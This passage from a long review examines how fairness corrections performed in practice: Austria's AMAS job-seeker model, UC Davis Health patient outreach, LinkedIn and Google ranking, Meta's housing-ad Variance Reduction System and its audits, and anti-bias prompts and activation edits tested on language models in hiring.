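The study compared the corrections only on historical data, so none of them affected real people. San Jose had, however, confirmed its model's accuracy in a four-month field trial in 2017, and Johnson County was still running a field evaluation when the paper appeared. Lamba and colleagues warn that fair predictions do not guarantee fair help. Staff may overrule the model more often for some groups than for others, and a student with an afternoon job may be unable to attend the extra lessons.

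### An Austrian employment model, tested on past job seekers

The Austrian public employment service introduced a model called AMAS in a 2018 pilot to help decide which job seekers should receive support such as training. People with more than a 66% chance of finding work soon would get less support, because they seemed not to need it. People with very poor long-term chances would go to outside providers, and most support would go to those in between. Critics objected that the published version of the main model lowered the scores of women and of people from outside the European Union. The data protection authority banned AMAS in 2020. The employment service won an appeal, but the case was still before Austria's highest administrative court when *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues, 2025) reported the first test of the model's fairness on real job seekers'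 data.

They rebuilt the version for young adults from its published coefficients and applied it to 678 people under 25 who had registered as job seekers in Vienna in 2014. They also trained a new model on 70% of these people, corrected both models, and tested everything on the remaining 30%. The model for young adults slightly raised women's scores, unlike the main one. Being rated as likely to find work was a disadvantage for anyone who needed support, so a positive gap in this table means that women were more at risk of losing it:

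| Model | Accuracy | Gap in true positive rates (women minus men) | Gap in false positive rates (women minus men) | False positive rate, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMAS | 67% | 19 points | 19 points | 7% |
| AMAS with equalized odds post-processing | 64% | −2 | 4 | 11% |
| New model | 69% | 40 | 23 | 13% |
| New model with reweighing | 66% | 10 | 9 | 11% |
| New model trained on data that hide sex | 64% | 14 | 6 | 19% |
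| New model with a fairness constraint in training | 66% | 7 | 0 | 13% |
| New model with equalized odds post-processing | 65% | −1 | 3 | 17% |

Every correction narrowed the gaps, and Achterhold and colleagues consider the loss of accuracy modest. The last column shows false positives, people who lose support because the model wrongly expects them to find work. Equalized odds post-processing made this error almost equally common for women and men, but raised its overall rate from 7% to 11% for AMAS and from 13% to 17% for the new model. Reweighing left larger gaps but slightly lowered the overall rate. A job seeker might reasonably prefer reweighing, even though equalized odds scores better on the fairness measures.

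The models also predicted too poorly to be of much use. About 66% of these job seekers did not find work within the required time, so a model that predicted that no one would find work in time would have been about as accurate as most of those in the table. Only half of the people AMAS rated as likely to find work did so, compared with the 73% reported in the employment service's own documentation.

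The test set was also small, with about 200 people, of whom only around 30 to 35 women and a similar number of men found work. Classifying one of these women differently would change the true positive rate for women by about 3 percentage points. The study is evidence that corrections can greatly reduce a large gap, but its results are not reliable enough to rank the corrections.

No job seeker received more or less support because of these corrections. The researchers knew who had found work in 2014, when caseworkers decided on support without AMAS, but they could not know how many more people would have found work if a corrected model had made the recommendations.

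### UC Davis Health changes its outreach

UC Davis Health uses a model to find patients who may need help managing their care. The model predicts the risk of an emergency visit or unplanned hospital stay over the next 12 months. Care managers review patients with a risk score of 60 or more and contact those who seem likely to benefit. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) describes how the health system checked this model for bias, using the records of 114,311 patients.

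The developers had trained the model on equal numbers of patients with and without the outcome, although only 4.6% of patients had an unplanned hospital stay and 2.2% an emergency visit. As in Amsterdam, this made the predicted risks far too high overall. The scores were also inconsistent across groups. Among patients with the same score, Black, Hispanic, Asian American and Pacific Islander, and multiracial patients had more unplanned hospital stays or emergency visits than White patients, and patients from the least healthy neighborhoods had more than those from the healthiest.

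Although the model understated Black patients' risk, at the threshold it flagged 51% of those who later had an unplanned hospital stay, compared with 39% of White patients, 35% of Hispanic patients and 30% of Asian American and Pacific Islander patients. Raising Black patients' scores to match their true risk would have widened the gap between them and White patients on this measure. The model also understated the risk of Asian American and Pacific Islander patients, but raising their scores would have narrowed their gap with White patients.

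The health system kept the same threshold for everyone, partly because staff could not contact more patients. It trained staff in how racism and poverty affect patients' trust, and had them try to reach patients several times on different days of the month. It also improved data collection for patients whose records were often incomplete. Care managers, not the model, made the final decision about whom to contact.

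These changes reached real patients, unlike the Austrian corrections and those of Lamba and colleagues. Gupta and colleagues conclude that their framework improved fairness, but they do not compare how many patients from each group enrolled before and after the changes, or how many stayed out of the hospital. Their hospital data can be used to judge the model's predictions, but not whether the new outreach helped. The analysis also left out 31,470 patients with missing information, most often their race or neighborhood, so it provides little evidence about people whose records are incomplete.

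## What happened when LinkedIn and Meta put corrections into production?

LinkedIn and Meta each corrected a live system, and each correction narrowed the gap it was meant to address. LinkedIn made most of its candidate lists representative by gender with no detectable harm to recruiters, but its published results don't show whether recruiters contacted or hired more women. Meta brought the audiences of housing ads closer to the populations that advertisers had targeted. But in an independent test, the corrected ads reached fewer people and cost more per person.

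### How LinkedIn reorders a list of candidates

LinkedIn Recruiter finds members who match a recruiter's search criteria, and a model ranks them by how likely they are to lead to a successful hire. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes LinkedIn's correction, a post-processing method that reorders the finished ranking.

The target for each search is the gender mix of everyone who matches the criteria. If a gender makes up a share p of the matching candidates, then the first k places should include at least p × k people of that gender, rounded down, and at most p × k, rounded up. The system fills the list from the top:

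1. If a gender is about to fall below its minimum, the system picks the highest-scoring remaining candidate of that gender.
2. Otherwise, it picks the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any gender that has not reached its maximum.
3. It moves to the next place and repeats these checks.

In an invented example, 40% of the matching candidates are women. The model's seven highest-scoring candidates are four men (95, 93, 92 and 90), a woman (88), a man (86) and a woman (85).

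| Place | Minimum women so far | Maximum women so far | Candidate chosen | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Man, 95 | Highest score |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | Man, 93 | Highest score |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Woman, 88 | The list needs one woman |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | Man, 92 | Highest remaining score |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | Woman, 85 | The list needs two women |

The first five places now include two women instead of one. The man with a score of 90 drops from fourth place to sixth. If the model had favored women, the same rules would have moved men up.

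LinkedIn chose post-processing because it works with any ranking model and engineers can add it without rebuilding the rest of the system. LinkedIn also filters the model's results before showing them, for instance by removing people who already work at the recruiter's company, so a correction applied earlier could lose its effect.

### LinkedIn's three-week experiment

Unlike Amsterdam, LinkedIn kept a clear comparison group. In a three-week test in 2018 involving hundreds of thousands of users, it showed corrected lists to a random half of the recruiters and the ordinary ranking to the other half. Results were representative in 33% of searches under the ordinary ranking and 95% under the corrected one. LinkedIn then extended the correction to all Recruiter users worldwide.

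This measure is strict, because a list fails if either gender falls below its minimum at any place. The 33% figure therefore doesn't show how far the ordinary lists were from their targets. A second measure does. For the gender with the largest shortfall in the top 100, it takes

skew = log(share of the top 100 / target share).

The average skew was −0.259 for ordinary lists and −0.011 for corrected ones. Geyik and colleagues define skew with natural logarithms, which would mean that the underrepresented gender typically had 77% of its target share before the correction and 99% after it. If the target were 40 women in the top 100, the number of women would rise from 31 to almost 40. The paper's worked example seems to use base-10 logarithms instead, which would make the figures 55% and 97%, but the correction removed nearly all of the shortfall in either case.

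The business measures were the number of messages recruiters sent to candidates and the number that received a positive reply. Both stayed within about 1% of their usual level, a difference chance could easily explain. This is good evidence that the new order did not discourage recruiters, at least over three weeks.

However, the message counts combine women and men, so they would have been the same if recruiters had skipped the candidates whom the correction moved up and messaged the same people as before. Geyik and colleagues do not report messages, replies, interviews or hires by gender. LinkedIn could probably have counted messages by gender in the same experiment, since it was already using gender to reorder the lists. The results show that the underrepresented gender became more visible, but they do not show whether its members received more job offers.

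The chosen algorithm can also miss the minimums when it corrects for more than gender. Geyik and colleagues prove that it always meets them for up to three groups, provided each group has enough candidates. With four or more groups, it can fail because two groups need the same place. In simulations with up to ten groups, failures became more common as the number of groups grew. Combining three gender categories with three age bands already gives nine groups. The paper includes another algorithm that always meets the minimums, but its rankings follow the model's scores less closely.

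LinkedIn later described its approach more broadly in *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, 2023), which distinguishes equal treatment by the company's models from the wider goal of equitable products. The paper focuses on equal treatment, whereas representative ranking is closer to the wider goal.

### Google corrects a recommender system

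Google tested a different kind of correction on a recommender system, which chooses and ranks items for each user. Items can also be grouped, for example by who made them. In *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons*, Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019) measure fairness with pairs of items. When a user clicks one of two items, a good ranking should have placed the clicked item higher. A ranking is pairwise fair between groups if it does this equally often whichever group the clicked item comes from.

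Suppose users choose between a video by a man and one by a woman. The system had ranked the man's video higher in 75% of the cases where users clicked it, but had ranked the woman's video higher in only 60% of the cases where they clicked hers. The system is then 15 percentage points worse at predicting interest in women's videos. Ordinary click records would distort this measurement because people tend to click whatever is at the top, so the researchers collected their comparisons through randomized experiments.

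Beutel and colleagues applied their correction while training a large production recommender. It adds a penalty when the difference between two items' scores is correlated with the group of the clicked item. Pairwise fairness improved significantly, which adds an in-processing method to the evidence from production systems. However, better ranking accuracy for a group of items does not establish that the people who made them gained an audience or income.

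### Why Meta changed its housing ads

An advertiser on Facebook or Instagram chooses a target audience, and Meta's algorithms decide which members of that audience see the ad. The algorithms can skew this selection by race or sex even if the advertiser's choices are neutral. In June 2022, the US government sued Meta, alleging that its system for housing ads discriminated on these and other grounds. Meta denied wrongdoing and settled the same day.

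The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) required Meta to stop offering housing advertisers a tool that found people similar to their existing customers. It also required Meta to build the Variance Reduction System, a correction for differences by sex and estimated race. The settlement included a $115,054 fine, the largest the Fair Housing Act then allowed, according to the Justice Department's page on the case. Meta's vice president of civil rights reported that the company launched the system for US housing ads in January 2023 and extended it to US job and credit ads by October (Austin, 2023, *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*).

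The system compares two sets of shares. The first comes from the eligible audience, meaning everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and saw any ad on Meta in the past 30 days. Each person counts once for every ad they saw. The second set describes the impressions of the ad itself, that is, the times Meta showed it. The formula is

variance = ½ × Σ |group's share of the eligible audience − group's share of the ad's impressions|.

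If women and men each make up half of the eligible audience but men receive 40% of the impressions, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 10%. To match the target, Meta would have to move 10% of all impressions from women to men. Meta takes people's sex from their profiles and estimates their race from surnames and postcodes, which introduces errors.

To change who sees an ad, the system changes the advertiser's bid. Ads compete for each viewer in an auction, which Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, summarize as

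total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score.

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the viewer will do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking. Suppose a landlord's ad has a bid of $2, a predicted click rate of 3% for a particular viewer and a quality score worth 1 cent. Its total value is $2 × 3% + 1 cent = 7 cents, so it loses to a rival ad worth 8 cents. If the viewer resembles people who have seen too little of the ad, the system might multiply the bid by 1.5, which raises the total to $3 × 3% + 1 cent = 10 cents, and the landlord's ad wins.

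A machine-learning module decides whether to raise or lower each bid. It receives a numerical summary of the viewer and the latest variance, to which Meta adds random noise for privacy. It does not receive the viewer's sex or race. Advertisers do not see the adjustments or what they cost.

### The official reviewer confirms the figures

The settlement does not require low variance for every ad. It sets targets for coverage, the percentage of housing ads whose variance stays below 10% or 5%. An outside reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, checks the results every four months. For May to August 2024, Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives these figures:

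| Measure | Target, ads with at least 300 impressions | Achieved | Target, ads with more than 1,000 impressions | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

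Meta met all eight targets. Guidehouse recalculated the coverage from Meta's data and got the same percentages. It also looked for technical choices that could have made the results look better than they were. For example, some samples of the eligible audience were too small, and the calculations left out some impressions because Meta could not establish a person's sex or race. Guidehouse recalculated coverage as if every affected ad had failed, and Meta still met the targets.

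Guidehouse checked the calculation carefully, but relied on Meta's figures. It received totals for each ad, not records of who saw the ad, and used invented data to test how Meta processes individual records. It ran no ads of its own and received no information about costs. Meta had proposed the firm and paid its fees, with the Justice Department's consent, as the agreement allowed.

The targets also do not isolate the correction's effect, because an ad whose audience would have been balanced anyway still counts as a success. Measuring that effect required running the same ads with and without the correction.

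### An independent test with 36 pairs of ads

Imana and colleagues tested Meta's correction as ordinary advertisers, without Meta's cooperation. They ran each ad twice, once declared as a housing ad and once undeclared. Meta's public statements implied that the declaration turned the correction on. The ads promoted a hair product, golf, two universities, an insurance product and a financial product instead of housing, because Meta could reject an undeclared housing ad.

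The researchers built audiences from North Carolina voter records, which list each person's race and sex. Each audience had 30,000 people, split equally between Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Meta tells advertisers the region of the people who see their ads but not their race, so the researchers chose Black people from some regions and White people from others and inferred race from region. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget. Six ads, two attributes and three audiences gave 36 pairs.

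The correction clearly worked for race. It reduced the variance from above 10% in all 18 tests to below 10% in all 18, and below 5% in 15 of them. For sex, the variance was already below 5% in 15 of 18 tests without the correction, so some of Meta's high coverage for sex may have little to do with it.

Outsiders cannot see the eligible audience that Meta uses as its target, so Imana and colleagues estimated it by averaging the audiences of the corrected ads. This method is partly circular because it assumes the correction hits its target on average. A separate check supports the estimate. When Meta matched the uploaded voters to accounts, about 43% of the matched people were Black, close to the 42% estimated from the ads.

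Alongside the improvement, corrected ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12%. These figures largely reflect the same result, since spending a fixed budget on fewer people raises the cost per person. Reach likely fell because the correction steers ads away from the people who are cheapest to reach. Declaring an ad as housing may also affect its delivery in other ways, and the two copies ran on separate audiences with different competing advertisers. The three repetitions make it less likely that this competition explains the whole difference.

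The researchers then looked at who lost exposure in the six tests of the hair product ad, which reached Black people and women more often without correction. In four tests, the corrected ad had a more balanced audience but reached fewer people in both groups, which is known as leveling down. In a fifth, one group lost substantial exposure and the other did not gain a corresponding amount. Six tests of one ad cannot show how often this happens, but they show that an ad can move toward Meta's target without reaching more people in the underrepresented group.

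### A weaker effect on job and credit ads

Meta was not legally required to correct job and credit ads, and the settlement's targets do not apply to them. Imana and colleagues retested the hair product ad, declaring it as a job or credit ad. Black people received 55% to 60% of the impressions, compared with 60% to 65% without a declaration and 43% to 44% when the researchers declared it as housing. The variance stayed above 10% in every job and credit test.

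The researchers used only one ad with three audiences, so the result may not hold for real job ads. Still, it suggests that a correction may not work equally well wherever a company says it uses it. Meta could be applying looser targets to these ads, which would explain the difference without any technical failure.

### Could Meta have balanced audiences more cheaply?

To find out whether the higher cost was inevitable, Imana and colleagues split the $20 budget of one corrected campaign into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, White women and White men. In most of the 36 comparisons, the split campaigns reached more people in every group than the corrected campaign did, and at a lower cost per person.

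Equal budgets do not guarantee equal exposure, because some groups may cost more to reach. The researchers report the reach and cost of the split campaigns but not their variance, so it is unclear whether this approach would meet the settlement's targets. Most advertisers could not split their budgets this way themselves, because they rarely know the race of their audience and Meta does not let US housing advertisers target people by sex. Meta could split the budget for them using the estimates it already makes. The experiment suggests that Meta's method is more expensive than it needs to be, but it does not provide a finished replacement.

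### What the companies' measures left out

LinkedIn, Google and Meta all measured exposure, and each measure could give a perfect score while a serious inequality remained. LinkedIn bases its target for each gender on that gender's share of the people who match a search. If a recruiter asks for ten years of unbroken experience, and this excludes more women than men, the target for women falls. The list can then meet the target even though the search has already skewed the pool. Geyik and colleagues say that their target roughly corresponds to equal opportunity, but only if everyone who matches the criteria counts as qualified.

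Google's measure, pairwise fairness, depends on clicks. If users avoid videos by women out of prejudice, the system can learn to rank those videos low and still satisfy the measure, because it covers only how the system ranks items that users click. The measure also excludes items that never reached the ranking stage.

Meta's measure counts impressions instead of people. Imana and colleagues give the example of an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. If the target is an even split, the ad's variance under this measure is zero.

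The formula can also miss the complete exclusion of a small group. Suppose 9% of an ad's eligible audience is Black, and the system gives all of their impressions to White people. The variance is ½ × (0.09 + 0.09) = 9%, which meets the 10% threshold. The ad would exceed the 5% threshold, but the settlement allows up to 43% of ads to do so for race.

Balancing race and sex separately can hide gaps between groups defined by both. If an ad for an evenly mixed audience reaches equal numbers of Black men and White women and no one else, the variance is zero for both race and sex, even though no Black women see the ad. Ebadolahi (2025) points out in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* that the system does not address such combinations, or other protected characteristics such as disability and national origin.

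Another gap is that coverage counts a small ad as much as a huge one. Imana and colleagues examined about 33,000 political ads, for which Meta publishes audience data. The largest 19% of the ads accounted for 79% of the impressions. If housing ads follow a similar pattern, Meta could meet the target for race at the 10% threshold while leaving most impressions uncorrected. There is no evidence that Meta does this. In Guidehouse's figures, coverage was slightly better for ads with more than 1,000 impressions than for the wider set, but the figures do not show the largest campaigns separately.

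### What happened after court oversight?

Court oversight of Meta's settlement was due to end on June 27, 2026, according to the Justice Department. Meta's duties under the settlement, and the court's power to enforce them, were due to end the same day. As of November 2025, the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* showed no extension or early termination.

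It is unclear whether Meta still uses the correction. When Meta updated its developer page *Special Ad Categories* in May 2026, it still required advertisers of financial products to declare their ads. On August 30, two months after oversight was due to end, a Meta help page still had instructions for choosing a special category, according to a copy saved by ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policies. But Meta also uses these declarations to restrict targeting, so it would need them even if it had switched the correction off.

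There is also little public information about how the system performed in its later years. The settlement called for a report every four months, but the Justice Department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists only five, the most recent from October 2024. Researchers could check whether the correction is still running by repeating the paired test, which would cost $1,440 for all 36 pairs at $20 per ad.

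## Do corrections to language models and image generators hold in realistic use?

Telling a language model not to discriminate is often not enough. Such instructions nearly removed gaps between groups in simple tests, but gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared when researchers added details of a real hiring process. Editing a model's internal activations worked better in the same tests, although a similar edit failed in another study when the prompt's format changed. Most models released since 2024 have shown fairly small gaps in large audits, even without a correction. The main evidence on image generators and chatbots in public use comes from the companies that make them.

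### Early corrections left bias behind

Older language systems represented each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and gave similar numbers to words with similar uses. "Nurse" was closer to "woman" than to "man", so researchers removed the part of each embedding that separated the sexes. In 2019, Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed that this mostly hid the bias. After the correction, "nurse" was about as close to "man" as to "woman", but it was still close to "receptionist" and other words stereotyped as female. A simple classifier could still tell which words had originally been closer to "woman" than to "man".

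Earlier tests had missed this because they measured the same distances that the correction changed. In 2021, Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no reliable relationship between a common bias score for embeddings and bias in finished applications, such as hate speech detectors. A developer who improved the score therefore still had to measure bias in the application's decisions.

### Telling a model not to discriminate

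Instructions are the easiest correction to use because an employer can add a sentence to a prompt without access to the model's internal workings. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, tested such instructions on Anthropic's Claude 2. They used a language model to write 70 yes-or-no questions, such as whether to offer someone a job, a mortgage or a visa, in which a yes always benefited the person. They then varied the person's age, race and gender to produce 9,450 prompts.

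They compared each group with white men aged 60:

score = log(p / (1 − p)) − log(p₀ / (1 − p₀)),

where p is the model's probability of saying yes to the group and p₀ its probability of saying yes to a white man aged 60. A score of zero means equal treatment. If p₀ is 50%, a score of 1 means that p is 73%.

Without a correction, Claude 2 favored women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and was less favorable to people over 60. Several instructions brought the bias scores close to zero. One of the most effective was a statement that discrimination was illegal, and another was a request to decide as if the profile contained no protected characteristics. With either instruction, the average score was about 0.15, which would raise a 50% chance of a favorable decision to 54%. The new decisions also had a correlation of about 92% with the original ones, so the model had not started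 giving everyone the same answer.

The prompts were short, and the researchers warned that real users might supply longer documents, such as résumés. They also found that the style of a question affected the scores about as much as the choice of correction did.

### Realistic details bring the gaps back

Karvonen and Marks tested four anti-bias instructions on 111 real résumés from information technology workers. They added names that suggested a Black or White man or woman and asked each model whether to interview the applicant. With a short prompt, the gaps between groups were close to zero, as in the earlier work. They then kept the instructions but added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests, they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

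With the details about Meta, the racial gap in interview rates rose from 2 points to 11 for Mistral Small, a model anyone can download. The gap was 6 to 9 points for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, leading commercial models in 2025 that have since been superseded. The largest gap in the study was 12 points averaged over the four instructions, though some individual instructions left gaps of up to 15 points. All the gaps favored Black applicants over White applicants and women over men.

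The gaps were hard to predict. In the Meta test, asking the commercial models to reason step by step before deciding removed the gap, but adding the top-10% rule brought it back. The gaps stayed about the same size when the researchers deleted the phrases praising diversity that came from Meta's careers page, so those phrases don't seem to explain why the models favored some groups.

A recruiter would not have detected the bias by reading the models' written reasoning either. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet's decisions on 63 résumés changed when only the signal of race or sex changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

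Other studies also found that instructions can fail:

- **Small models.** Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, asked Google's Gemma 2B to decide on invented university applications. Their bias score runs from 0, when an applicant's apparent race never affects the decision, to 50. A plain instruction not to discriminate raised it from 13.5 to 19.6. Another instruction reduced it to zero, but only because the model then rejected everyone.
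- **Japanese résumés.** Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested five models on 60 résumés in a standard Japanese format. On a 10-point scale, applicants with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on average than the same applicants with men's names. An instruction to ignore name and gender narrowed the gap somewhat in GPT-4o, Gemini and DeepSeek but widened it in Llama. Across all five models, it made no meaningful difference.
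- **Hiring with photographs.** *DSO* (2025) tested models that read both images and text. In a hiring task, the gender gap within occupations was 35.2% for one model without a correction and 34.6% with an anti-bias prompt.

*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that anti-bias prompts were often ineffective in simulated hiring. An employer therefore cannot assume that an instruction that worked in a published test will work with its own prompts and model.

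### How activation editing works

Karvonen and Marks then edited the models' activations. They ran Tamkin and colleagues' invented scenarios through each model and compared the average activations for Black and White people, and for women and men. The differences gave one direction for race and one for gender in each of the model's layers. During use, the edit replaces every activation v with

v′ = v − (v · u₁ − b₁) u₁ − (v · u₂ − b₂) u₂.

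Here u₁ is the race direction and u₂ is the gender direction, each scaled to length 1. v · u is the activation's position along direction u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions.

Suppose texts about women have an average position of 2 on the gender direction and texts about men have an average of 6, so the midpoint is 4. The edit moves an activation at 5.5 down to 4, and one at 2.5 up to 4. Later steps can no longer use this direction to tell texts about women from texts about men. The rest of the activation, which may describe the applicant's experience, stays nearly the same.

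The edit reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test and usually to less than 1 point. The directions came from short invented scenarios, but they also worked on real résumés with company details. They still worked when the researchers removed the names and signaled race through college affiliation, using Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, and Georgetown and Emory for comparison.

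The early embedding corrections also removed a gender direction, and Gonen and Goldberg's findings suggest that other traces of gender could remain. However, Karvonen and Marks measured whether interview decisions changed, which matters more to applicants than whether traces remain. They were not trying to remove every trace.

The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. A simpler edit, which set the position along each direction to zero instead of the midpoint, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. In settings that already had little bias, the midpoint edit changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points. These checks don't show whether the edited models still picked the best applicants, because the study had no record of how well the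 applicants would do the job.

This method requires the ability to change a model's internal calculations. An employer can do that with a model it downloads and runs itself, but not with GPT or Claude, which it pays to access. The companies that run those models could apply the edit, but the study did not test it on any commercial model.

### Does an edit work with a different prompt?

Nguyen and Tan had less success with a related method. They looked for the part of an activation that carries an applicant's race and replaced it with the average over many applicants. This reduced Gemma 2B's bias score from 13.5 to 5.8 for university admissions and from 8.6 to 5.3 for hiring. With a small Llama model, the method worked for admissions but not for hiring.

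They then applied the edit they had fitted to admissions prompts in three new settings:

| New setting | Bias score before | Bias score after | Change in acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring instead of admissions | 7.3 | 2.7 | +4 points |
| The same facts in a bulleted list | 9.5 | 3.1 | −37 points |
| Race stated openly instead of implied by a name | 22.3 | 4.8 | +21 points |

The bias score fell each time, but the edit was useful only in the first setting. With the bulleted list, the edit cut the model's acceptance rate from about 41% to under 4%, leaving few acceptances to distribute unequally. When the prompt stated race openly, replacing the entire activation with an average worked about as well, so the benefit did not depend on finding the part that carries race.

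The two studies differ in several ways that could explain their results. Karvonen and Marks edited activations at every layer and for every piece of text, in models with 12 to 27 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Nguyen and Tan edited activations at one layer and only for the last piece of text, in models with 2 or 3 billion parameters, and altered a much larger part of each activation. Neither study shows which difference matters. Nguyen and Tan also chose prompts because they produced racial gaps, so their starting scores do not show how biased these models usually are.

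*DSO* adjusts a model's activations and lets the developer set how strongly to intervene. At full strength, it halved the gender gap in the photograph-based hiring task, from 35.2% to 17.6% in the smaller model and from 28.0% to 14.0% in the larger one. Accuracy on questions with a clear answer fell by 3.0 and 2.1 points, respectively. A weaker setting reduced the smaller model's accuracy loss to 0.7 points but left a gender gap of 26.8%.

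Changing activations can also affect unrelated behavior. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured 67 behaviors in three models and found widespread side effects when researchers pushed activations toward one behavior. The study does not show that moving activations to a midpoint, a gentler change, causes the same problems. A knowledge test such as MMLU would miss most of these side effects, so a developer should also check the acceptance rate, as the bulleted-list result shows, and any other behavior the product depends on.

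### Newer models start with smaller gaps

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applicants for real US job postings. The applicants in each pair differed only in name, and the model decided whether each should get a phone interview. The prompt contained no anti-bias instruction. The table shows results for six of the models. Positive numbers mean the model favored White applicants or men, and negative numbers mean it favored Black applicants or women.

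| Model | Racial gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.1 points | +1.9 points |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Not significant | −5.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.1 | +0.1 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, was the only one that significantly favored White applicants or men. Among the later models, the largest racial gap was 3.0 points in favor of Black applicants. By comparison, a field experiment at 108 large US companies found that employers contacted White applicants 1.6 points more often than Black applicants. The racial and gender gaps for GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, were small enough to be due to chance.

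These gaps are in the same direction as those Karvonen and Marks found, but most are much smaller. The audit's prompts gave the employer's name and location but did not describe its culture or include a top-10% rule, so the results don't show whether such realistic details would widen the gaps.

*Minimal But Conditional* (2026) tried harder to provoke bias in three current models, using weaker candidates, more casual prompts and language about cultural fit. The gaps by race and gender stayed very small. The models could tell strong candidates from weak ones, so ignoring the résumés does not explain the small gaps. The one downloadable model did react to a few explicit signs of minority status.

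In the newest study, *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 572 résumés for 11 jobs using a fixed list of seven criteria, such as required skills and experience. Changing the applicant's apparent gender, ethnicity or region of origin had no significant effect on average scores or ranks. The largest average difference in score was about 0.3 points out of 100.

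A correction can improve little when a model has almost no gap, as the benchmark tests of group-specific thresholds also suggested. An employer should therefore measure the gap in its own process before adding an instruction or an edit, and measure it again when it changes models.

### Why did the gaps change direction?

Developers may have caused the newer gaps themselves. After a model has learned from large amounts of text, they train it further to follow instructions and behave acceptably, a stage called post-training. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared ten models before and after this stage. Post-training increased the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for Black applicants by 413%, and the disadvantage for disabled applicants by 152%.

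These percentages are large partly because the original effects were small. Before post-training, the models hardly responded to anything in a profile, including qualifications. Post-training increased the weight they gave to qualifications by 235% to 352%. Much of the change may come from the models learning to use the profile at all, although the effects of race and gender grew somewhat more than those of qualifications.

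Across 20 models after post-training, women were 13% more likely to be selected than otherwise identical men, Black applicants were 8% more likely than White applicants, and disabled applicants were 6% less likely than applicants without a disability. In the one model family with fully public training data, the safety examples mentioned disability less often than gender or race, especially in examples that argued for equal treatment. This fits the idea that post-training helped the groups it covered most, but the study did not test this by changing the examples.

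A correction for race and gender can miss this problem. Karvonen and Marks's edit, for instance, has no direction for disability, and it covers only Black and White applicants and only women and men.

### What a small average gap can miss

A name can change many decisions even when the average gap is small. In Gao and colleagues' audit, Llama-3.1-8B gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. Most of these differences canceled out, leaving a gap of 3 points. A correction that closed that gap could still leave thousands of decisions dependent on a name.

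Some decisions change even when the prompt stays the same. Ul Haq and colleagues ran the same résumés through each model seven times and shortlisted the five applicants with the highest average scores for each job. In a single run, an average of 30% of the shortlisted applicants fell out of the top five with GPT-6 Luna, and 18% with GPT-6.1 Sol. Ties between applicants caused part of this. Changing an applicant's apparent group had effects of roughly the same size or smaller. An auditor who ran each version of a résumé only once could therefore mistake random variation for discrimination or miss a small bias.

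The way an auditor asks for a decision can also make a model look biased. Many audits show a model two résumés and force it to choose one. *Beyond the Name* (2026) made 41,717 such comparisons, and one group appeared to be selected only 0.39 times as often as another. The difference came from the forced-choice format and the order of the résumés, not from bias. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign, so an employer that trusted this result might have corrected a gap that did not exist.

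Models can also favor different groups in different decisions. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés. Each résumé had male and female versions with the same education, skills and work history. All five models gave the male versions higher average salaries, by 1.0% to 2.8%. They favored the male versions even when the prompt told the model to act as a senior expert with formal training in ethics or fairness.

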